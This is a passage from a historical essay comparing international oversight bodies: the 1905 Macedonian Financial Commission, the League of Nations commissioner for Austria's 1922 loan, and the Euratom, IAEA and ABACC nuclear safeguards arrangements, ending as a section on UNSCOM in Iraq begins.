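The Porte refused on 12 July. It argued that foreign finance officers would interfere directly in its internal affairs, that the powers had repeatedly promised to respect Ottoman independence, and that even the Mürzsteg programme did not clearly provide for such a commission. It said it had met all its obligations and that its agreement with the bank was working. Aristarchi Bey, an Ottoman jurist and diplomat, added in the foreign press that Europe tolerated the Balkan states' own breaches of the Treaty of Berlin, the 1878 settlement under which the powers were demanding reforms.

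Ünver considers this a solid legal case, but the Porte could appeal only to the governments that were pressing it, whereas the French bondholders in Egypt had been able to go to court. An unnamed foreign adviser gave the Sultan a tactical reason to hold out anyway. If the powers got what they wanted by sending a few notes, one of them would soon demand something worse, but if they had to use force, they would hesitate before trying again. According to Ünver, the Porte seems to have followed this advice.

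In October the four powers sent their delegates to Uskub without the Porte's consent, and the Porte declined to recognise them. It rejected a seventh note on 23 November. Then, as a fleet from five powers prepared to leave Piraeus, it offered to accept the commission on three conditions. The delegates would be called financial advisers, the Ottoman government would pay them, and it would appoint the inspectors for the provinces. The second and third conditions would have given the Ottoman government control over pay and the commission's staff. The ambassadors agreed to change the title if the Porte accepted everything else in writing by eight o'clock on the evening of 26 November. The Porte asked for two or three more days.

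The fleet landed troops on the island of Mytilene that day and seized the customs house and telegraph office. Germany sent no ships, and its ambassador told the Porte that his country had joined the other powers only to steer the affair in the Ottomans' favour. He also kept the Porte informed of what the ambassadors decided at their meetings.

The Porte then proposed instead that each of the four other powers have its own civil agent, with the same rights as the Austro-Hungarian and Russian ones. Britain, France, Italy and Russia were willing to consider this, but Austria-Hungary threatened to pull out of the fleet. Austria-Hungary would share control of the finances, but not its special position in the reforms as a whole. The other powers gave way to keep the group together.

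On 5 December the Porte accepted the commission, subject to amendments. One of the Sultan's secretaries wrote in his diary that Abdülhamid feared the ships would come to Constantinople and shell his palace. The fleet still went on to occupy Lemnos, and the ambassadors ended the operation on 16 December, after ten days of bargaining over the text.

The Porte secured a member appointed by the Ottoman government on the commission and a requirement that the inspectors be Ottoman subjects. The next foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the Commons that Lansdowne had authorised both concessions to keep the powers acting together, and that they "did not materially weaken the Commission" (Hansard, 1906). Grey was probably too optimistic about the inspectors. Their job was to watch the tax collectors, and an Ottoman subject whose family and career were in the empire had much more to fear from Ottoman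 officials than a foreigner did.

### What the commission could examine, order and report

The note of May 1905 gave the commission supervision of the regular collection of taxes, including the tithe on crops. The provinces had to submit their budgets to it before final adoption. It could change any item of revenue or spending that broke the law or did not suit the country's economic needs, and it could name an inspector in each province to oversee tax collectors. According to Hansard, Earl Percy, a junior minister, said the delegates could deal with "all matters which involve considerations of finance".

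It was less clear whether the commission could get anyone dismissed. When a member of parliament asked if it could secure the removal of corrupt officials, Percy replied that corruption was "manifestly incompatible with efficiency of administration", according to Hansard. Two days later, Lansdowne answered a similar question in the Lords with the terms of the note. Neither man pointed to an express power of dismissal, and the commission probably had none.

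The commission in Macedonia began work in January 1906 with an initial two-year mandate. By March it had settled the budgets of all three provinces and forwarded them to the Porte. According to Hansard, the budgets gave £768,697 to civil administration, of which about a tenth went to justice and 3.5% to the police department. The delegates also answered to their own governments. Hansard records that when members of parliament wanted accounts of Macedonian revenue and spending later that year, Grey said he would ask the British delegate for them.

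The commission could correct the budget of a school or a court, but it had no authority over military spending, which did most to unbalance the accounts. A French report that Akhund cites called this the commission's most serious defect. The army was absorbing much of the provinces' revenue, and the Sultan seems to have known it. In the secretary's diary, the Sultan says the powers made their demands because the army was wasteful and soldiers had raided the local treasuries like bandits.

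### Why the gendarmerie did better than the civil agents

Most British observers agreed that the gendarmerie was the best part of the programme. Radovich calls it the only area of achievement by early 1905. Lord Newton told the Lords in July that it had succeeded, at least partly, because it was international and not "under the exclusive influence" of Austria-Hungary and Russia. He concluded that the powers should replace the civil agents with a commission on which every power had an equal place.

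In 1904 Austria-Hungary proposed to put the gendarmerie's foreign officers under a council that it and Russia would run. Hilmi Pasha approved because he thought more international machinery would mean less efficiency. France, Britain and Germany rejected the plan, which kept the gendarmerie from being controlled by only two of the powers.

Newton's comparison is still weak evidence for his conclusion. The two civil agents followed one official around and had no power to enforce their opinions, as Newton himself said. The gendarmerie had new recruits and dozens of officers living in the districts. Lansdowne explained that the reform had really replaced an "ill-paid, ill-fed, ill-armed" body with a new force. Better pay and more people on the spot could account for much of the difference, whichever powers were in charge.

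The gendarmerie was also less international in practice than Newton suggested, since a single power ran each sector. He and Lansdowne both praised the British sector in particular. Newton thought the villagers trusted British officers because Britain did not want to annex territory. If he was right, a power's lack of territorial ambition mattered more than the number of powers involved. He could have tested his claim better by comparing the Austro-Hungarian and Russian sectors with the other three, but he did not.

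The foreign officers were most useful as witnesses. Lansdowne said that when Turkish troops committed excesses, the officers' presence gave the powers reliable information on which to base complaints, and that these complaints had led to some punishments. He believed their presence had also prevented excesses, as at the village of Smol, where troops had overcome an insurgent band without harming the inhabitants. A traveller whom Newton quoted found the officers "powerless to prevent the excesses and barbarities" but thought that having impartial observers there did considerable good. The Earl of Crewe doubted that so small a force could do much more than deter some outrages, and pointed to the massacre of about forty people at the village of Kuklitch.

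The Financial Commission tested Newton's idea of equal control, with disappointing results. Akhund says disorder in the provinces and misunderstandings among the members limited what it did. In 1907 the powers proposed to reform the courts as well, with three Christian and three Muslim inspectors who would depend on the commission. Britain wanted European inspectors, while Austria-Hungary wanted Ottoman subjects. The ambassadors met several times without agreeing and shelved the project in February 1908. Equal control had stopped two powers from dominating the reforms, but it also meant that any serious disagreement could halt reform.

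### Abolition and the historians' verdicts

In July 1908 the Young Turk revolution forced Abdülhamid to restore the constitution, and the civil agents left that year. Akhund describes the Financial Commission as active until 1908, but it still formally existed on 17 August 1909, when the ambassadors told the Porte that the powers had decided to abolish it. *Turkey* (Gisborne Times, 1909) reported that the Porte was delighted and that the commission's members would enter Turkish service to help reorganise the finances of the whole empire. This would give the Porte the foreign financial advisers on its own payroll that it had requested in 1905.

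Akhund accepts that the Mürzsteg programme failed to bring peace and that its reforms mostly added complicated international machinery to the existing administration. One article made matters worse by promising to redraw administrative districts to suit the "different nationalities", after which rival churches and armed bands fought to have villages counted as Greek or Bulgarian. Akhund still considers it an achievement that six powers jointly supervised reforms under a time-limited mandate without going to war.

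Ünver is more critical of the powers. He treats the naval demonstration as an early example of coercive diplomacy, which uses threats and limited force to change another government's policy, and he stresses that its success did not make the demands just. He also defends the Porte against the charge that it merely put off the inevitable, because the delay gave it time to try to divide the powers and soften the terms. The two concessions support this defense. Radovich sees the reforms as stopgaps, because Britain thought only self-government would solve the Macedonian question but would not send ships or troops on its own to impose it.

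## The League of Nations commissioner in Austria, 1922 to 1926

When four governments agreed in 1922 to guarantee a loan to Austria, they put the money under a single commissioner who answered to the Council of the League of Nations, the League's executive body. The delegates on the Macedonian Financial Commission had answered to their own governments. The guarantors of the Austrian loan also had their own committee, but it could deal only with the commissioner.

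Austria came out of the war as a small republic with an imperial capital. Kolasa (2019), reviewing Marcus (2018), *Austrian reconstruction and the collapse of global finance, 1921-1931*, notes that the country had lost the revenue and open market of the Habsburg empire but still had to pay the empire's civil service pensions. The currency collapsed in 1921, and hyperinflation followed. Many economists blamed the printing of money, while others thought the country could not survive alone. Marcus argues that speculation and capital flight caused the collapse, because people who expected the crown to fall sold it, which made it fall. By February 1922 Austria's credit was so poor that the only special security for a £2 million British loan was a set of Gobelin tapestries. A minister told the Commons that the official overseeing the money would be "a substantial controller" (Hansard, 1922).

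### The three Geneva Protocols

Chancellor Ignaz Seipel signed three protocols at Geneva on 4 October 1922 (League of Nations, *Treaty Series*, 1922). In the first, Britain, France, Italy and Czechoslovakia promised to respect Austria's independence and seek no exclusive economic advantage there. Austria promised not to give up its independence, which in practice ruled out union with Germany.

The second protocol allowed Austria to borrow up to 650 million gold crowns. The League's Financial Committee, a group of treasury officials, bankers and economists, expected a deficit of 520 million over two years. The other 130 million would repay advances that the four governments had made that year. Each guaranteed 20% of the 520 million, and together they guaranteed all of the 130 million, which raised their combined share of the full loan to 84%. *The Financial Reconstruction of Austria* (1923)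 explains that this spared other guarantors from underwriting repayments in which they had no interest.

The loan went on sale in the summer of 1923, and its guaranteed part came to 585 million. Britain, France and Czechoslovakia each guaranteed 24.5% and Italy 20.5%, while Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark shared the remaining 6%. These figures come from Bosmans's *De Nederlander Mr. A.R. Zimmerman als Commissaris-Generaal van de Volkenbond in Oostenrijk* (1973), a study based on League and Austrian archives.

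Only Austria signed the third protocol. In it, the government promised to balance its budget within two years, stop issuing paper money, and ask parliament for a law that would let it carry out the reforms without further votes. It also accepted a Commissioner-General.

### What the Commissioner-General controlled

The Council chose Alfred Zimmerman, the mayor of Rotterdam, who reached Vienna in mid-December 1922. At home he was known for his authoritarian manner and his hostility to socialism. He was responsible to the Council, which could remove him. Austria paid for his office, but the Council approved the expenses, so the government could not pressure him by cutting his budget.

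The loan money was in a blocked account at the Austrian National Bank, and the government could not spend it without Zimmerman's authorisation. He also controlled a second account, which received the customs duties and tobacco revenues that Austria had pledged to the lenders. If he thought the government was managing those revenues badly enough to endanger their value, he could require it to hand them over to a special administration. The government also needed his consent to take out new loans.

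The commissioner had obligations to Austria in return. He could set conditions for releasing loan money only to advance the reforms or protect the pledged assets. If the government thought he was abusing his authority, it could appeal to the Council. He sent the Council a report every month, and the guarantors' committee received it without delay.

Bosmans describes the monthly routine. Each department gave the finance ministry its estimates for the next month by the 26th. The ministry cut them to fit the agreed limits and passed the result to Zimmerman, who could demand more cuts before he released any money. On the 15th of each month he received the previous month's accounts and checked whether the government had spent the money as it had said it would.

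While bankers were arranging the loan, Zimmerman also had to help sell it. He wrote a reassuring statement about Austria that went out with the prospectus. In a letter to Arthur Salter, a senior League official, he compared himself to Janus, the god with two faces, because he had to show one expression to the Austrian government and "an utterly different expression to the public" and to anyone who could influence the financiers. An auditor who helps raise money for the body he audits has a reason to soften his published findings.

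### The guarantors' committee

The Committee of Control represented the states that would have to pay if Austria did not. Each of the four main guarantors had 20 votes, and the others had one vote for each 1% they guaranteed. The committee approved the terms of the loan. It could demand accounts of the pledged revenues and require Austria to pledge more if those revenues looked too small. Any member could ask for information about the reform programme.

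The committee could make representations to Zimmerman, the Commissioner-General, who had to attend its meetings or send someone, but it could not give him orders or dismiss him. It also could not bypass him, because the second protocol allowed it to communicate only with him. If the committee or any one guarantor suspected abuse, it had to appeal to the Council, which also had final authority to interpret the protocols.

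The division of powers between the two bodies was open to dispute. Austria needed the consent of both Zimmerman and the committee to borrow outside the programme or to lower a pledged tax far enough to threaten the loan payments. Britain, France and Italy also had permanent seats on the Council, so they could press the same point there and on the committee.

Italy was the most dissatisfied. Bosmans finds that it had expected a special role in the foreign control in return for its help, got very little of that role in the protocols, and pressed for it throughout 1923. When Zimmerman invited a Frenchman to examine the tobacco monopoly, Mussolini intervened, and Italy threatened to block the loan unless it got the job. Zimmerman gave way. Before the Italian expert's report was published, an Italian trade journal printed details from it, along with condescending remarks about the monopoly, and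 the Austrian government found the report easy to ignore.

### Which body should supervise him

The guarantors had a good claim to supervise Zimmerman themselves. If the tobacco revenue fell short, British, French and Czechoslovak taxpayers would have to make up most of the difference, so their governments had reason to read the accounts closely. The four main guarantors also had to persuade their parliaments to approve the guarantee, and would have to explain any losses to them. Japan had guaranteed nothing, although it also had a permanent seat on the Council.

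But a guarantor could want more from Austria than repayment. Marcus (2020), in *Austria, the League of Nations, and the Birth of Multilateral Financial Control*, argues that handling the reconstruction at Geneva kept Austria's neighbours from using it for their own foreign policy. Kolasa adds that the League's impartiality made foreign control easier for Austrians to accept. The tobacco affair supports Marcus's argument. Italy got its way by threatening the loan, even though it had no authority over Zimmerman. If the guarantors had supervised him directly, Italy could have made such demands much more often.

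The League was less neutral between Austria and its creditors. Warnock (2016), in *The first bailout*, argues that the scheme owed less to idealists at Geneva than to governments, particularly the French and British, that wanted Austria to survive as part of the post-war order. She also stresses the influence that financial elites had through the Financial Committee. According to Bosmans, the Council always followed that committee's recommendations on Austria, and Zimmerman depended heavily on the Bank of England in monetary matters. Zimmerman also bought $5,000 of the loan, which gave him a small personal stake on the lenders' side.

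### The budget dispute of 1924

Before Zimmerman arrived, a temporary League delegation had agreed with the government on how fast the deficit should shrink. Bosmans gives the limits in paper crowns. At his rate of 14,400 to the gold crown, they come to the following amounts, in millions of gold crowns:

| Period | Spending | Revenue | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 1923 | 285 | 144 | −141 |
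| July–December 1923 | 268 | 189 | −79 |
| January–June 1924 | 239 | 218 | −21 |
| July–December 1924 | 219 | 231 | +11 |
| Each half-year from 1925 | 175 | 245 | +70 |

From 1925, Austria was to spend no more than 350 million a year. Zimmerman's power to enforce this depended on the government needing his money every month, and by the summer of 1923 it no longer did. The government had drawn more than it needed from the blocked account in the first half of the year, and the state's accounts were so complicated that Zimmerman could not see this from the monthly budgets. He made the government cover its own deficits for several months to use up the reserve, but the reserve lasted because taxes were bringing in far more than the delegation had forecast. Austrians were making money by speculating, first in shares and then against the French franc, and they were spending it.

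At the end of 1923 Zimmerman was inclined to accept these developments. Pierre Quesnay, a Frenchman on his staff, argued for keeping to the original plan, and members of the Financial Committee backed him. Zimmerman came to agree and told the government to get on with the reforms.

The government wanted a higher ceiling and permission to invest the part of the loan it no longer needed for deficits. In mid-1924 the Austrian assembly unanimously passed a "normal budget" with spending of 520 million and revenue of 533 million. TIME reported that the parties had put aside their differences to show unity to the Council, which had to approve the budget. The Council asked Zimmerman and the Financial Committee to look into the requests. They waited until late summer to see what damage that spring's Vienna stock exchange crash had done.

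In September the Council set the ceiling at 495 million and allowed another 50 million for investment. It had refused Austria's figure but granted 145 million of the extra 170 million a year Austria had asked for. The decision was still unpopular in Austria, because Austrians thought their country had already met its obligations and expected Zimmerman's control of the budget to end. Instead, the Council would end his control only if Austria kept to the new limits. This gave the Council leverage over a government that could now manage without the loan money.

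The Council had not said where the 50 million would come from. The government argued that it could take the money from the blocked account whatever the state of its finances. Zimmerman released money only when the government did not have enough of its own. He could insist on this because his signature was still required, but withholding money did not help him enforce the rest of the programme. For example, Austria had agreed to dismiss 100,000 public employees by July 1924, but it was 33,000 short at that date, and only 14,000 more left in the next two years. Bosmans concludes that from the summer of 1923 Zimmerman could do little except appeal to the government's sense of duty.

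### Complaints about lost sovereignty

The Social Democrats called the Geneva agreement a *Knechtungsvertrag*, a treaty of enslavement. They thought Austria could solve its problems without foreign help, and they feared that Seipel would use the emergency powers to undo what they had gained since 1918. The League delegation wanted those powers in a constitutional law so that a later socialist government could not simply cancel them. Passing such a law required socialist votes. The two sides compromised on a special council of ministers and members of parliament that would have a say in how the government used the powers. The socialists voted for this compromise but against the Geneva protocols. The council worked for only a few months, and then the government went back to parliament.

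Marcus disputes the view of later Austrian historians that the League imposed a "financial dictatorship". He finds that the Austrian government stayed in control and that the League's representatives were largely immobilised. He calls the charge of financial colonialism "entirely misplaced", because the government used the League as a scapegoat for unpopular policies and the League used Austria to build its reputation. The shortfall in dismissals supports his view that Zimmerman was weak.

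Zimmerman's weakness does not fully answer the complaint. Austria's government could largely decide what to cut, but Geneva set the spending ceiling. In 1925 the Financial Committee also refused to allow another loan to electrify the railways, which Kolasa suggests one could see as a necessary investment. He criticises Marcus for assuming that austerity was right without discussing the economic arguments against it. Warnock blames the programme for unemployment and for tension between the central government and the city of Vienna. Martin, in *The Meddlers*, sets the League's economic work in the wider history of empire, where outside control of a weaker state's finances was familiar.

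### How control ended

Under the third protocol, Zimmerman's job would end when the Council found that Austria's financial stability was assured. In September 1924 the Council made the test stricter. Austria had to complete the remaining reforms and keep both its 1925 accounts and its 1926 budget within the new limits, and the economic situation had to inspire confidence. Bosmans points out that the last condition went beyond the protocols. It also strengthened Zimmerman's position, since the Council usually relied on his judgement. According to TIME, he warned Austrians in one report that control could never end unless they returned to "notions of economy and saving".

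By August 1925 Zimmerman thought Austria had done enough for the League to relax its control in minor matters. In December the Financial Committee discussed who would oversee the unspent loan money and the pledged revenues after he left. The guarantors' committee also needed a new way to communicate with the Austrian government, because until then everything had gone through him. The Council voted to end his administration on 30 June 1926. The guarantors' committee continued, since the lenders still had to be repaid.

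In 1932 the British government called the reconstruction "a startling success", because Austria had balanced its budget, stabilised its currency and borrowed on its own credit in 1930 (Hansard, 1932). But Austria's largest bank, the Creditanstalt, had suspended payment in 1931, and the country was in trouble again. The protocols had given Zimmerman wide powers over the state's finances but none over private banks.

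## Nuclear inspectors with a regional and a global authority, 1957 to 2026

In most of the European Union, two bodies check that civilian uranium and plutonium do not go into weapons. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, sends inspectors to nuclear plants in its member states, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does too. By its own count, the IAEA had inspection agreements in force with 191 states in mid-2025. Unlike Austria's guarantors in the 1920s, who could act only through the League's commissioner, the IAEA has its own inspectors inside the plants. The argument has been over how much of the inspection work the IAEA should do itself and how much it should leave to Euratom.

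### What the inspectors check

Nuclear safeguards are mainly a form of stocktaking. For each part of a plant, the books show how much uranium or plutonium should be there: the last measured stock, plus what has come in, minus what has gone out. Staff then measure what is there. The difference between the two figures is called "material unaccounted for", and a small difference is normal because no scale or chemical test is perfect.

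Seals and cameras cover the time between measurements. *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, a 1973 explanation by the IAEA official Fischer, describes the work at different kinds of plant. At a reactor that changes its fuel once a year or less, an inspector may mainly need to check that the seal on the reactor vessel is unbroken, while a camera records the refuelling. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are harder to inspect because material flows through them as gas or liquid, which is easier to divert and harder to measure, so inspectors need samples.

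These methods suit material that a state has declared. Inspectors can use them to detect a loss from a known store, but learn much less from them about an undeclared plant.

### The self-inspection objection

Kratzer notes that Euratom dates from March 1957, some months before the IAEA. The United States wanted to help build reactors in Western Europe, and in 1958 it accepted that Euratom would do its own inspections. Sterling Cole, the American who was the IAEA's first head, fought this as "self-inspection" and lost. He thought other regions would demand the same privilege.

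The quarrel became more serious when governments began negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1965. States without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them, and someone had to verify that they kept the promise. Goldschmidt writes in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that Euratom's non-nuclear members wanted its safeguards to count as equal to the IAEA's and to exempt them from IAEA inspection.

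Euratom's non-nuclear members objected to IAEA inspection partly because Euratom was already inspecting their plants. British diplomats reported fears across Western Europe that the IAEA would absorb Euratom's powers and that its inspectors would steal commercial secrets, according to a Wilson Center summary. West German firms expected to be at a disadvantage because France, as a nuclear power, would escape inspection. Bunn (2006), one of the American negotiators, adds in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* that some IAEA inspectors might be Soviet nationals, and that West Germany and Italy were not sure they wanted to give up nuclear weapons for good.

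The Soviet Union wanted the IAEA alone to verify the treaty. It argued that a regional body, especially Euratom, would to some extent let the Germans inspect themselves. The argument was weak if Moscow feared a secret West German programme, because Euratom's other members had good reason to expose one. It was much stronger if the members acted together. *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* (1967) reports that Moscow also objected to American readings of the treaty that would permit a nuclear-armed, united Western Europe. Euratom's inspectors would not have protected against that outcome.

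An American official suggested a compromise modeled on company accounting, in which Euratom would act as a firm's own bookkeepers and the IAEA as the outside accountants who periodically check their work. West Germany and Italy were not persuaded, and in 1966 the United States submitted a draft treaty with no inspection article.

Bunn and a colleague then worked out a text with two members of the Soviet delegation in Geneva. None of them had authority to change position, so each side reported the text to its capital as the other's draft. The text let states make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", an idea from the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev. In October 1967 the American ambassador to the European Communities assured Euratom that its members could negotiate as a group (Schaetzel (1967), in *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert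 Schaetzel*). The final treaty kept Timerbaev's phrase and did not name Euratom.

Euratom's non-nuclear members signed the NPT but would not ratify it until they had satisfactory terms from the IAEA, which gave them a strong bargaining position. The CIA's *IAEA-EURATOM* (1972) reported that by February 1972 IAEA staff had offered to have their inspectors routinely verify Euratom's records instead of inspecting plants themselves. Other governments limited how much the IAEA could concede. Japan would not accept terms more burdensome than Euratom's, and the CIA expected Moscow to resist special privileges for Western Europe.

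### The 1973 agreement

The two sides agreed on a text in July 1972, after seven rounds of talks. Euratom, the IAEA and seven states signed it in April 1973, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/193, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark ...* (1973). Euratom was like the donor in relation to a West German fuel plant, as the wider body, and like the ministry in relation to the IAEA, as the host authority.

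Under the agreement, Euratom collects reports from the operators, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA monthly updates on changes in stock. The IAEA must verify Euratom's findings, including by taking independent measurements. The agreement therefore recognised the Europeans' system and guaranteed their critics that the IAEA would do more than review Euratom's reports.

The agreement favoured observation. The IAEA was to inspect at the same time as Euratom, attend only some of Euratom's inspections, and watch Euratom's inspectors at work whenever this was enough for its purposes. It could take its own measurements if the two bodies had agreed on this beforehand, or if an unforeseen need was essential and urgent. Euratom had to give the IAEA its working papers from inspections that the IAEA attended and its inspection reports from the rest.

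Euratom and the states kept some control over access. They had to approve each IAEA inspector, although repeated refusals could go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member governments sit. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in the plant and the records. The IAEA usually had to give a day's notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere, but it could make some visits unannounced.

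The agreement also capped routine inspection according to the "effective kilograms" that a plant holds or handles in a year, a measure that counts plutonium and highly enriched uranium more heavily. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, effective kilograms are the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A plant using plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, can receive up to 30√*E* inspector-days a year, where *E* is the number of effective kilograms, and this limit never falls below 450. A plant making ordinary reactor fuel can receive up to 100 + 0.4*E* inspector-days. Within the cap, the IAEA should take account of the quality of Euratom's work and its independence from the operators.

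### One inspection, from the scales to the two reports

A hypothetical plant makes fuel from uranium enriched to 4%. It began the year with 70,000 kg of uranium, received 410,000 kg and shipped 400,000 kg, so its books show 80,000 kg. The 400,000 kg shipped counts as 640 effective kilograms (400,000 × 0.04²), so the cap on inspection is 356 inspector-days a year (100 + 0.4 × 640).

For the annual stocktaking, the operator lists 500 containers, and Euratom tells the IAEA in advance what will be there to inspect. Inspectors from both bodies arrive together. They compare the list with the books, check the seals and choose 40 containers at random. Euratom's inspector sees each one weighed and takes a sample. The IAEA's inspector watches and takes duplicate samples from 10 of the 40 to check both the operator's figures and Euratom's.

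Fischer describes this as a "thin" layer of sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. If 50 of the 500 containers held less uranium than labelled, Euratom's 40 samples would have about a 99% chance of including at least one, and the IAEA's 10 would have about a 65% chance. The IAEA therefore relies on Euratom for much of its assurance, and the duplicates help it judge whether Euratom's figures are believable. Fischer adds that the selection must be purely random and that the IAEA must be able to verify both the operator's measurements and Euratom's.

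A stocktaking that finds 79,960 kg leaves 40 kg unaccounted for. If the measurements are accurate only to within 100 kg, that gap is not evidence of theft, though a small theft is still possible.

Euratom draws its own conclusion under its own treaty and passes its working papers to the IAEA. The IAEA states how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is, and informs Euratom of its results and conclusions. Neither needs the other's approval to reach its conclusion. The IAEA must keep the details confidential and can publish a summary only if its Board and the states or Euratom agree.

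If the IAEA's laboratory finds 3% enrichment in a sample that Euratom measured at 4%, the IAEA can ask for more samples and an instrument check, but must pay for the extra sampling. Officials from both bodies can take the problem to a liaison committee. If the explanations are still inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, but it needs Euratom's agreement to enter places outside the usual limits. A dispute can go to the Board and then to five arbitrators, whose decision is binding.

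Arbitration could take a long time, so the agreement lets the Board call for essential and urgent action without waiting for the arbitrators. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can report this to the UN Security Council. It does not have to prove that any material was diverted, and Euratom cannot take the finding to arbitration. The IAEA can also withhold a conclusion, as it did in 2025 for previously declared material at several Iranian facilities, according to the European Union.

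### Joint teams and the New Partnership Approach

The IAEA and Euratom first divided the work in two ways. At some plants the IAEA observed Euratom's inspectors, and at others the two formed joint teams. Both arrangements wasted a lot of time, because observing an inspection takes as long as doing it. In *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995), two IAEA managers, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, judged the IAEA's effort at fuel plants to be much higher than necessary. The IAEA had taken more than 300 samples in Euratom countries in 1990, and the two managers assumed that Euratom had taken at least as many. The combined total would be about twice what the two bodies needed.

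In April 1992 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, and the European commissioner responsible for Euratom signed the New Partnership Approach. It ended the observation and joint-team arrangements and introduced the principle of "one job, one person", with quality checks so that each body could rely on the other's work. The two would also share laboratories, use common equipment and replace some visits with cameras and automatic instruments. Blix told the Board that members would not accept anything "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA still had to get all the information it needed, meet its own inspection goals and reach its own conclusions.

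Thorstensen and Chitumbo report large savings:

| Where the IAEA inspected | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after |
|---|---|---|
| A uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| A first plant making mixed uranium-plutonium fuel | about 650 | 330 |
| A second plant making mixed fuel | about 410 | 290 |
| All the Euratom states under the agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

Total person-days fell by 60%, but the new approach was not the only reason. Two large facilities had shut, and one of the mixed-fuel plants was not fully operating. The three plants in the table account for 825 of the 1,800 person-days saved. Person-days measure how much time inspectors spend, so the fall cannot show whether they were still as likely to catch a diversion.

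When the two bodies share work, each may assume the other has checked properly, which is the problem in Gailmard's model of two overseers. If both use the same laboratory, its mistakes can affect both bodies' findings. The IAEA tried to limit these risks by making the shared equipment hard to tamper with. At ordinary reactors, for example, Euratom's inspectors could install and remove sealed cameras, but devices on the cameras recorded where they had been, and staff from both bodies reviewed the footage together in Luxembourg.

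The two-layer system is still in place. According to the European Commission (2025), new Euratom rules on reporting nuclear material replaced the 2005 rules on 6 July 2025, and the changes include "a more graded approach". The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) opens with an article by Anne-Friederike Mildenstein on how Euratom's safeguards work with the IAEA's.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

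Argentina and Brazil built a regional inspectorate before either had joined the NPT. According to a timeline by Nuclear Engineering International, in November 1990 they created a common system of accounting for nuclear material and began reciprocal inspections. In July 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, to run the system. That December the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which came into force in March 1994.

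Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants for ABACC, and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. The IAEA works alongside them. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, one principle of the arrangement is that the two agencies should draw independent conclusions. The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), from the Centre for International Law, follows the Euratom agreement closely, including the requirement for independent IAEA measurements, but some working rules differ.

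| Matter | Euratom agreement, 1973 | Four-party agreement, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Examining a plant's design | Euratom and the IAEA do it jointly | ABACC and the IAEA each do it |
| Inspection papers | Euratom sends working papers if the IAEA attended, and reports otherwise | ABACC sends reports on all its inspections |
| Samples | Both normally sample the same random batches together | Both sample the same random items together, unless ABACC needs none |
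| Liaison committee | Euratom and the IAEA sit on it | ABACC, the IAEA and both governments sit on it |

Cross-inspection answers the simplest form of the objection that countries are inspecting themselves, since no inspector checks a plant in their own country. Each country also has a strong interest in knowing what its neighbour is doing. The remaining danger is that the two governments agree to overlook each other's violations. This would require fewer governments to cooperate than in Euratom, so the IAEA's own measurements matter at least as much here.

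### Can ABACC stand in for the Additional Protocol?

The Additional Protocol is a further agreement that a state can sign, based on a model the IAEA's Board approved in 1997. It requires the state to report more of its nuclear-related work, such as research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and gives inspectors access to more places. Its main purpose is to help them find undeclared activities.

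In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, tightened its rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. A buyer would need an Additional Protocol in force or, until it had one, a regional accounting and control arrangement that the IAEA's Board had approved. The alternative suited Argentina and Brazil, neither of which had adopted the protocol. Both belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so it was unlikely to adopt a rule that excluded them.

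There is a reasonable case for counting ABACC as a substitute for the protocol. The four-party agreement covers all nuclear material in both countries' nuclear activities, and two inspectorates check it. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich (2012) describe the system as strict in *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers*. Brazil also has an old complaint about fairness. Goldschmidt recounts that it objected in the 1960s to a treaty that restricted some states and left the nuclear powers free, and the protocol requires still more access from the restricted states. More access can also put technical secrets at risk. The 1991 agreement already lets the two governments show the IAEA sensitive designs on their own premises instead of sending copies to Vienna.

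The technical case against accepting a regional inspectorate in place of an Additional Protocol is stronger. A second set of inspectors makes it harder to falsify the accounts at a declared plant, but it does not give inspectors access to an undeclared one. The experience of Euratom's members without nuclear weapons supports this case. They have had a regional inspectorate much longer than Argentina and Brazil, and they have also had an Additional Protocol in force since 2004.

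The IAEA can reduce routine inspections in a state that accepts the protocol if it can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without the protocol, its yearly conclusion covers only the material that the state has declared.

ABACC reaches its own conclusion each year. For 2021, ABACC (2022) found that both countries had complied with all the terms of their bilateral agreement, and it praised the coordination with the IAEA that had kept joint inspections going. ABACC also held its general course for inspectors online for the first time.

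## Weapons inspectors under the Security Council or a group of powers, 1991 to 2026

IAEA inspectors enter a country under an agreement signed by its government, but after the Gulf War of 1991 the UN Security Council imposed inspectors on a defeated Iraq and supervised them itself. Five countries on the Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) each have a veto. One powerful member could therefore use the inspectors for its own ends, or the members could disagree and leave them without support. These risks returned when groups of powers tried to disarm Syria and limit Iran's nuclear programme.

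### UNSCOM and its borrowed staff

Under the ceasefire, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time. They answered to an executive chairman, who answered to the Council. A small group of diplomats and specialists advised him but had no authority over him.

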